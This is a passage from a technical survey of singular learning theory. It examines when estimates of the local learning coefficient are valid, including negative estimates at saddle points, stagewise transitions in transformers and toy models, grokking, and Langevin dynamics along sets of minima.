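In their troubleshooting advice, Lau and colleagues give two explanations for negative estimates. Either w* is not near a local minimum, or it is one but the chain has moved to a region of lower loss. With a smaller step size or a shorter chain, the sampler stays close to w* but may explore too little. A larger γ also keeps it close but has the drawback described in the previous section. They therefore recommend keeping γ small and lowering the step size while lengthening the chain.

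This recommendation can help if numerical error carried the chain out of a true minimum. At a saddle point it does not. With a weak prior, a downward direction contributes about

−½ (exp(εnβaT) − 1)

after T steps of size ε, which is the formula for short chains from the previous section with the sign of the curvature reversed. Only the product εT matters, so halving the step size and doubling the length of the chain changes nothing. With the settings that Lau and colleagues used for their largest linear networks, a direction with curvature −0.01 contributes −0.5, and one with curvature −0.1 contributes about −700. A shorter chain would hide both.

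Lau and colleagues removed the negative estimates from their ResNet18 results by hand. If some checkpoints were not minima, those whose estimates were too low but still positive would remain in the averages.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* reports the same problem in a setting where exact coefficients are available. At critical points with low loss, the estimates were close to the exact values, and across critical points they were in the right order. At points with higher loss, some estimates were negative, and the trace of one chain shows a sudden drop to a lower loss. The researchers used the same sampler settings throughout because they could not predict which critical points a training run would visit. They found that a smaller step size can reduce the problem but requires more sampling steps.

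Elliott and colleagues describe the risk differently. One pitfall they list is that the sampler spends much of its time at parameters that perform better than w*, in effect training the model. They associate this with a weak prior, a large nβ and a *small* step size. The two accounts are compatible. A large step size can push a chain out of a true minimum, but it also inflates the contributions of steep directions, which can hide a fall in loss elsewhere.

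They chose γ = 200 and nβ = 1,000. By the quadratic formula, the posterior then stays near w* unless some curvature is below −0.2, a limit about 140 times looser than in the example with a million samples. The same settings give little weight to upward directions with curvature well below 0.2. Elliott and colleagues also warn against raising γ and lowering nβ too far, because the differences in regret then become so small that noise dominates them.

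*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) reports negative estimates of the local learning coefficient for networks trained to solve the heat equation. Training uses no examples of the solution and instead reduces the mean squared residual, the average squared amount by which the network's output violates the equation at randomly chosen points. The sampler used all 256 points at every step, so batch noise cannot explain the negative values.

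Barajas-Solano argues that the estimate must be positive if w* is a local minimum, so a negative estimate shows that w* is not one. This inference is too strong, because the estimate can also be negative when a chain leaves a local minimum for a lower one, as Lau and colleagues point out. For early checkpoints, however, it is plausible that w* is not a local minimum. Barajas-Solano warns that the small estimates at these checkpoints reflect parameters that training has not yet brought to a minimum.

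Barajas-Solano also had to choose σ, the assumed standard deviation of the residuals, and rejected σ = 0.01 because the estimates were often negative. With σ = 1, they settled near 9.5. Changing σ does not turn the parameters into minima. The loss is the mean squared residual divided by 2σ², and a squared residual cannot be negative, so the estimate can never be lower than −nβ/(2σ²) times the mean squared residual at w*. For one of the trained networks, the mean squared residual was about 0.0000185, so the lowest possible estimate there is about −4.3 with σ = 0.01 and −0.0004 with σ = 1. With σ = 1, the estimate at a fully trained network could not have been visibly negative, whether or not the network was at a minimum.

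### Measuring behaviour instead of loss

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, avoid the problem by changing the function that defines the region whose volume they measure. They fix a network, which they call the anchor. Their function is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the anchor's outputs and another parameter's outputs on the same inputs. This divergence is zero at the anchor and never negative, so the anchor is always a minimum, even if it is a saddle point of the loss or a network halfway through training.

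They measure the volume of a neighbourhood in which the cost stays below a threshold ε. The neighbourhood is a star domain, meaning it contains the whole straight line from the anchor to each of its points, so its volume can be computed from distances. The algorithm picks a random direction, finds the distance from the anchor at which the cost first reaches ε, raises that distance to the power of the number of parameters N, and averages over directions.

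A few very flat directions dominate such an average, and a random sample almost never includes them. Scherlis and Belrose say the plain estimate is usually "millions of orders of magnitude too small". They therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for this in the average. An unbiased estimate of a positive quantity is unlikely to be far too large, so they treat the largest estimate as the most accurate.

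For example, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a randomly initialized Pythia model with 31 million parameters has a probability of about 1 in 10^(360,000,000) of lying within 0.01 nats of the trained one. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. The figure is probably this high because the method still underestimates the volume and because training has moved some weights into the tails of the initial distribution.

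They want the volume itself, at any ε, so that they can compare unrelated networks, whereas the local learning coefficient gives the volume's exponent in the limit of small ε. They say they also need only a few samples, while the usual sampler for the coefficient needs many passes over the data to converge. In their experiments, networks that had overfitted and generalized badly had smaller neighbourhoods.

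The exponent of the behavioural volume can also be used, and it gives a coefficient at every parameter. This is the local learning coefficient when the true distribution is the network's own current output. That distribution is realizable by construction, so the free energy formula holds near w* under the theory's other assumptions. Ji and colleagues used the same kind of loss, which compares the network with its own current output, for their billion-parameter model.

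At the origin of the two-weight linear network, the behavioural K is (ab)², and the coefficient is ½ with multiplicity 2. With three weights, the coefficient is still ½, but the multiplicity is 3. These values do not depend on the true slope. The coefficient is the same at a saddle point and a global minimum if the network computes the same function in the same way at both.

The behavioural coefficient equals the ordinary one if w* reproduces the truth, but the two can differ at other minima. In the earlier example, where the best parameters form a circle of different distributions, the ordinary loss gives λ = ½ at every point of the circle. The behavioural loss near such a point is comparable to θ² + s⁴, which gives ¾, because moving along the circle changes the distribution but not the ordinary loss. The behavioural coefficient therefore measures how tightly the weights fix the current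 function, and it cannot replace λ(w*) in a free energy used to compare how well regions fit the data.

Unlike its exponent, the volume changes under a smooth change of coordinates. Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume relative to the distribution from which training starts, so their numbers also depend on that choice. The star domain can leave out equivalent networks that are connected to the anchor by a curved path. In the two-weight network with K = (ab − 1)², the points (1, 1) and (2, ½) compute the same function, but K reaches 0.016 on the straight line between them. A star domain around (1, 1) with a threshold of 0.01 therefore excludes (2, ½).

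### Telling a minimum from a saddle point

A negative estimate shows that the chain found a lower loss than at w*, or that the reference loss was wrong. It does not show whether the chain moved off a saddle point, finished an incomplete training run or crossed into another basin. The loss trace helps when only a few directions affect the loss. In a large network, the trace can stay well above the starting loss even at a saddle point, because thousands of upward directions contribute to it.

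A direct check is to compute the gradient g on the full dataset. The gradient changes the estimate by at most about (nβ|g|)²/γ. With a million samples and γ = 100, this is below 1 if |g| is below 0.00014. The gradient must be this small, but that doesn't rule out a saddle point.

Many saddle points can be distinguished from minima by checking whether the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative. For a large network, one can compute this eigenvalue from Hessian-vector products without forming the full matrix. Checking the loss along random directions is less reliable because it can easily miss negative curvature. If the Hessian has 999 eigenvalues equal to 1 and one equal to −0.5, the loss increases along almost every random direction.

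A clearly negative eigenvalue rules out a minimum of the loss on that dataset, and comparing it with −γ/(nβ) shows whether the sampler will run away. An eigenvalue of zero doesn't show whether the point is a minimum, since w⁴, −w⁴ and the three-weight network all have a zero Hessian at the origin. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, studies an alternative training method that, for linear networks, in effect minimises a rescaled squared error. The thesis includes a proof that this error's saddle points of rank zero are strict, meaning that they have a negative eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue test would detect them.

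Repeating the estimate with a weaker prior is another check. The values in the table come from the quadratic formula with a million samples and two directions, one of which always has curvature 1.

| γ | Other curvature 0.0004 (minimum) | Other curvature −0.0004 (saddle) | Other curvature −0.001 (saddle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.30 | −0.81 |
| 50 | 0.68 | −0.19 | diverges |
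| 30 | 0.75 | −13.3 | diverges |

As γ falls, the estimate can only rise at a quadratic minimum, but at the saddle points it drops, slowly at first and then abruptly. With γ = 1,000, all three cases look alike. In a large network, many nearly flat upward directions can raise the total enough to hide the drop until γ is close to the point of divergence. The chain must also be long enough for γ to matter, and in several of the published settings it was not.

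Resuming training near w* checks directly whether the loss can fall further. One first moves w* slightly in a random direction, because gradient descent started exactly at a saddle point does not move, and then runs gradient descent on the full dataset. In the three-weight network, this takes the loss from 1 to 0 after almost any small displacement, although the Hessian does not reveal a direction of descent. A fall of Δ in the loss is large enough to matter to the estimator when nβΔ is of order 1 or more, which at a million samples means Δ above about 0.000014.

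How far the loss falls matters because all these checks use the empirical loss, while the definition uses the population loss. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean w², and the true mean is 0. The population loss then has a minimum at w = 0 with λ = ¼. The empirical loss differs from its value there by w⁴/2 − x̄w², where x̄ is the sample mean, so w = 0 is a local maximum of the empirical loss whenever x̄ is positive, as it is in half of all datasets. With a million samples, x̄ is typically about 0.001 in size. If it is positive, the curvature at w = 0 is about −0.002, which the eigenvalue test would flag, but resuming training lowers the loss by only x̄²/2 = 0.0000005, or half a nat over the whole dataset. With a weak prior, the estimate of λ at w = 0 is still positive, about 0.17.

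## Local values measured along training runs

Researchers often apply the estimator to checkpoints from the middle of training. Most of these checkpoints are not minima, so the definition of λ(w*) does not cover them. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives the usual justification, which treats the neighbourhood of any parameter on the training path as a "local Bayesian model". Such a model always has a posterior and a free energy, but the free energy need not contain a term λ log n, as the saddle x² − y² showed. The case for estimates at checkpoints therefore depends mostly on whether they change when something else about the network changes.

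### Steps up as the loss falls

The toy model of superposition is the easiest case to check, because researchers know the exact local learning coefficients of some of its critical points. The version in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* has 18 parameters, which are a bias and a two-dimensional vector for each of six features. It compresses the features into two numbers and then reconstructs them, and each input contains only one non-zero feature. At the critical points, the tips of some of the vectors form a regular polygon, and in the standard form the other vectors have length zero.

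| Critical point | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth bias negative | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias positive | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

In the first row the output for the sixth feature is always zero, so small changes to that feature's arrow and bias do not affect the loss. Rotating all the arrows together does not affect it either. Removing these three parameters and the rotation leaves 14 of the 18 dimensions, and λ is 14/2 = 7. In the second row the output for the sixth feature is always 1/12. This lowers the loss by 0.007, but the loss then depends on all three parameters, and λ rises by 3/2.

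The researchers trained the model with SGD on 1,000 samples and estimated the coefficient during training. One set of runs started close to a square, and another set of 400 runs from draws of the posterior for 100 samples. In both sets the loss stayed level near the values of known critical points and dropped suddenly between them, and the estimate rose at each drop. The paper calls this pattern "opposing staircases". The estimate is most safely read as a local coefficient at the lower losses, since the negative estimates in the previous section occurred at the squares, which have a higher loss.

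The pattern resembles the competition between neighbourhoods in a Bayesian posterior, where more data shift the mass to regions with lower loss and a higher coefficient. The paper conjectures that every jump during training has a counterpart in the posterior, and calls this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Its analysis supports the hypothesis for all but two of the observed jumps and is inconclusive for those two. The converse does not hold, because the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 samples, close to the predicted 600, but no SGD run made that jump.

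Elliott and colleagues found staircases in reinforcement learning. Their agent, a network with 15 convolutional layers, controls a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In 40 per cent of the training episodes the cheese is in the top left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The environment has only 14,520 states, so the agent's regret can be computed exactly. They estimated the local learning coefficient at six checkpoints in each phase of 25 runs.

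| Phase | Behaviour | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

If training had stopped in phase 2, the mouse would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues see this as an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in some situations. According to their free energy formula, the posterior can put more weight on such a policy, because it is simpler, until there are enough data.

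It is doubtful that phase 1 is a minimum. The mouse moves up half the time even when the cheese is directly to its left, and moving left more often in that state would lower the regret. Phase 1 can be a local minimum only if no small change to the weights produces that improvement.

Nobody knows the critical points of transformers in advance, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used estimates of the local learning coefficient to divide training into stages. They smoothed the curve of estimates, plotted it against the logarithm of training time, and put a stage boundary wherever the curve was level. One of their two models is a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters.

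- Up to step 900, it learns which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow which.
- Up to step 6,500, it learns common sequences of several tokens and starts to use their positions.
- From step 6,500 to step 17,000, in two stages, it forms induction heads. These are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again.

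The other model has about 50,000 parameters. Each input lists examples of a linear rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new number. During the first 1,000 steps it learns to answer zero, which is the best answer for a model that ignores the examples. By step 40,000 it has learned to use the examples.

The agreement between stages and abilities comes partly from the method, because the researchers fixed the stages first and then looked for matching changes in the network. They found none in the last stage of each model. The stage boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for calling the curve level.

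Later work applies the method to parts of networks and to larger networks. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* tracks individual attention heads through the training of a two-layer transformer. Ji and colleagues list applications to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. They point out that at this scale researchers had no independently identified mechanism to compare the estimates against.

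### Why the estimates are stable away from minima

Hoogland and colleagues state that their checkpoints are typically not local minima. They still obtained stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough localizing prior, and they describe the reason as an open problem. They speculate that the estimator returns the learning coefficient of some other function that has a critical point at the current weights.

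Their sampler settings explain much of the stability. For the language model, nβ was about 22 and γ was 100. By the quadratic formula, a direction of negative curvature makes the estimate diverge only if the curvature is below −γ/(nβ), which is −4.6 here. A gradient of length 0.5 lowers the estimate by at most about 1.2. For the regression model, γ equals nβ, so the estimate diverges only for curvature below −1, and a direction with curvature −0.1 contributes only −0.06. In effect, the sampler explores the loss plus a quadratic penalty centred on the checkpoint, and the checkpoint is close to a minimum of that sum.

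However, the same settings also hide most of the shallow upward directions. To contribute even half of its full ½, a direction needs a curvature of 4.6 in the language model and 1 in the regression model. A direction with curvature 0.01 contributes only 0.001 in the language model and 0.005 in the regression model. These estimates are therefore closer to a count of steep directions than to the exponent in the volume law.

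That count can still be informative. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues compared it with the trace of the Hessian (the sum of all curvatures) and the Hessian's largest eigenvalues. The curvature measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000 they fell while the estimate was still rising, and from about step 120,000 they rose while it was falling.

The researchers conclude that the estimate detects degeneracy that the Hessian statistics miss. However, a quadratic loss can produce the same divergence. If 10 directions steepen from curvature 10 to 30 while 100 directions flatten from 1 to 0.2, the trace rises from 200 to 320. With the regression model's settings, the estimate falls from 29.5 to 13.2, because steepening an already steep direction adds little to it. The comparison shows that the estimate differs from the trace, but not that it measures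 anything beyond the Hessian's full list of curvatures.

Elliott and colleagues faced a related choice, because each agent's regret function depends on how often the cheese is in the corner and on the discount factor, which makes later rewards worth less. To compare agents trained under different settings, they propose estimating all the coefficients under one fixed regret function. They argue that this is legitimate because the optimal policies and the intermediate phases are the same for all settings strictly between 0 and 1.

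Functions with the same minima can have different values of λ, as w² and w⁴ do, but the regret functions have the same λ at an optimal policy. The regret is the sum, over all possible paths, of each path's probability times its shortfall from the best reward. Whatever the settings, the shortfall is zero for the shortest paths and positive for all others. Any two of these regret functions therefore lie between constant multiples of each other near an optimal policy, which makes their λ equal. This argument fails at phases 1 and 2, where the regret can go down as well as up. Estimates of λ can differ even for optimal policies, because the constant multiples affect them at finite nβ.

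At local minima that are not global, their free energy formula also requires relatively finite variance. Elliott and colleagues note that the formula does not need this condition if the exact regret replaces the sampled one, and that their estimator targets this version.

### Falls while the loss barely changes

The estimate sometimes falls during training. In the language model it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as the first parts of the induction circuit formed. In the regression model it fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000. During that time many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, and the model's answer came to depend on a few directions of its internal state. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall, since many other weights then hardly affect the output. The model also became worse at handling unusually large inputs. In the gridworld,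 the estimate drifted down during the second half of phase 3, although the policy hardly changed.

Neither of the usual accounts of stagewise learning predicts such falls in λ. In the theory of linear networks that move from saddle to saddle, solutions become steadily more complex, and in the typical Bayesian transition, λ rises. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but say that a full explanation is missing.

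Grokking is the best-known example of a network changing while its training loss stays nearly constant. The network first memorizes its training examples and predicts badly on new ones, then starts to generalize after much more training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* explains this as a move between two basins with near-zero training loss, from a memorizing one with a higher local learning coefficient to a generalizing one with a lower coefficient.

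The experiments used a network with one hidden layer and a squared activation, which learned to add numbers modulo 53. With 1,024 hidden units, the estimate of the local learning coefficient, averaged over 100 random seeds, rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on new examples rose sharply. Training accuracy stayed the same during the decline. The trace of the Hessian followed the estimate until the network generalized, then rose while the estimate kept falling. The paper attributes this last phase partly to weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights.

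The paper also derives coefficients for the two kinds of solution. For p numbers and K hidden units, a generic generalizing solution has λ = K(3p − 1)/2, and a memorizing solution has λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For the network in the experiment, λ is therefore 80,896 for the generalizing solution and between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing one, whereas the explanation requires the generalizing solution to have the smaller λ.

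The two values belong to different models, however. The memorizing formula assumes a frozen hidden layer and counts only the output weights, while the generalizing formula counts all the weights. The regular value, half the number of parameters, is 81,408. A generic generalizing solution is already within 1 per cent of this, so a memorizing solution could have only a slightly higher λ. The explanation can work if the trained network in effect uses far fewer than 1,024 distinct units, which the paper allows for and which would lower λ in proportion. So far the evidence for the ordering comes only from the estimates, although the formulas correctly predict that the final estimate grows linearly with both p and K.

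Checkpoints from grokking suit the theory better than those from the other studies in one respect. After memorization the training loss is close to zero, its lowest possible value, so the weights are nearly at a minimum. But the paper uses the loss on a fixed dataset, and a memorizing solution minimizes that loss without minimizing the population loss. The λ/n law for predictions on new data therefore does not apply to it.

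### Differences between runs

Hoogland and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The first four stages of the language model appeared in every run, and the regression model varied even less. Elliott and colleagues found the three phases in most runs, but the estimates varied so much that a value of 200 could belong to either phase 2 or phase 3. They had also selected the training settings that most often produced two transitions. When the discount factor was higher and the cheese was in the corner equally often or somewhat less often, the agent skipped phase 2. Similarly, the toy model researchers chose a start near a square because it leads SGD through critical points with high loss.

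A forum report from 2026 examines the toy model without such a favourable selection. Of 20 runs that differed only in their seeds, only about a quarter showed a clear plateau followed by a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2. In those runs, the estimate was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. But the network's features had already emerged around step 700, long before the jump, and the estimate tracked the jump, not the emergence of the features.

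The same report varied how often features are absent from the input. When they were absent 30 per cent of the time, the network represented only two features and made no jump, yet the estimate drifted about three times as much as when they were absent 70 per cent of the time. So a changing estimate does not show that a new structure is forming. The comparison is imperfect because the frequency of features also changes the loss function, and the estimate depends on how steep that function is. Still, the result weakens any interpretation of the curve that is made without other measurements. It does not contradict the opposing staircases, which concern drops between critical points, not the first appearance of features.

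Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether how long grokking takes depends exponentially on the difference in free energy before and after it. This hypothesis comes from the theory of chemical reaction rates. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, with 40 per cent of all pairs as training data, and 168 grokked. A straight-line fit explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada counts its negative slope as support for the hypothesis, although the formula as printed implies a positive slope.

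In 60 runs of the toy model, the sign of the slope depended on the method for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada calls that experiment inconclusive. In chemistry, the reaction rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which cannot be calculated from the difference between their energies alone. Lakkapragada proposes estimating such barriers next.

### Noise along a set of minima

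The falls at constant loss suggest that training drifts towards parameters with a lower coefficient even when the loss gives it no reason to. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, shows how random noise could cause this. Let K be an analytic loss whose lowest value is zero, and let the weights follow

dw = −κ∇K(w) dt + √2 dB,

where κ is a large number and B is Brownian motion, a random motion that is equally strong in all directions. This is the sampler from the section on estimation without its localizing prior, in the limit of tiny steps, with κ = nβ. It also describes SGD with learning rate 1/κ if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. For large κ, weights that start at a zero of K stay close to the zero set, and the question is where they go along it.

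In the earlier example K = w1² w2⁴, λ is ¼ on the line w2 = 0 and ½ on the line w1 = 0 away from the origin. Suppose the weights start on the line w1 = 0 at w2 = 1. The loss confines w1 to a range of width about 1/(√κ·w2²), which widens as w2 approaches zero. Weights moving randomly spend more time where the range is wider, so along the line they behave as if a force of −2/w2 pulled them towards the origin. This force grows without limit as they approach the origin, which they reach after an average time of ½.

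From there the weights move onto the line w2 = 0 and do not return. Noise also pulls them towards the origin along this line, but the force is only −1/(2w1), too weak to hold them there. On the cross K = (bc)², whose two lines have the same coefficient, the weights reach the centre and stop, because the multiplicity is higher there. The same calculation for the cusp (w1² − w2³)² gives a pull strong enough to trap them at the tip, where λ is 5/12, compared with ½ on the rest of the curve.

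For a general analytic K, Larsson groups the zeros by their pairs (λ, m) and orders the pairs as Lin does. The Dirichlet form, an integral of products of gradients, determines a random process such as this one. The theorem shows that, after rescaling and for suitable test functions, this integral converges on each group as κ grows. The limit describes a process that moves continuously within its group until it reaches a group with a smaller pair. This suggests that the weights pass through smaller and smaller pairs, down to the smallest that a continuous path through the zero set can reach.

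The theorem identifies the limiting motion on each group, but Larsson does not prove that the original process converges to it, or that the motions on successive groups join into one process. The theorem also makes several assumptions that do not match ordinary training.

The first is the noise, which in SGD comes from the random choice of batches and depends on the weights. If a network fits every training example exactly, the gradient on every batch is zero, so SGD without weight decay stops, but the noise in Larsson's equation continues. Larsson says that noise shaped like the Hessian is of particular interest but that the method does not immediately cover it.

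The result also requires an analytic loss, which generally excludes ReLU networks, and weights that start on the zero set. One can apply it to a connected set of local minima by restricting attention to a suitable region. It is not known whether a similar pull exists along sets of near-minima, where most checkpoints lie.

The theorem still holds with weight decay, but weight decay adds a second force that pulls the weights towards smaller values along the set. Either force could make the estimate fall after memorization, and the grokking experiments do not distinguish between them.

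Larsson's K is the loss on a fixed training set, and the limit is taken as the learning rate becomes small. Watanabe's results concern the population loss as the number of samples grows. A pull towards degenerate minima of the training loss therefore does not yet imply better predictions on new data, and Larsson leaves the connection between the two settings as an open problem.
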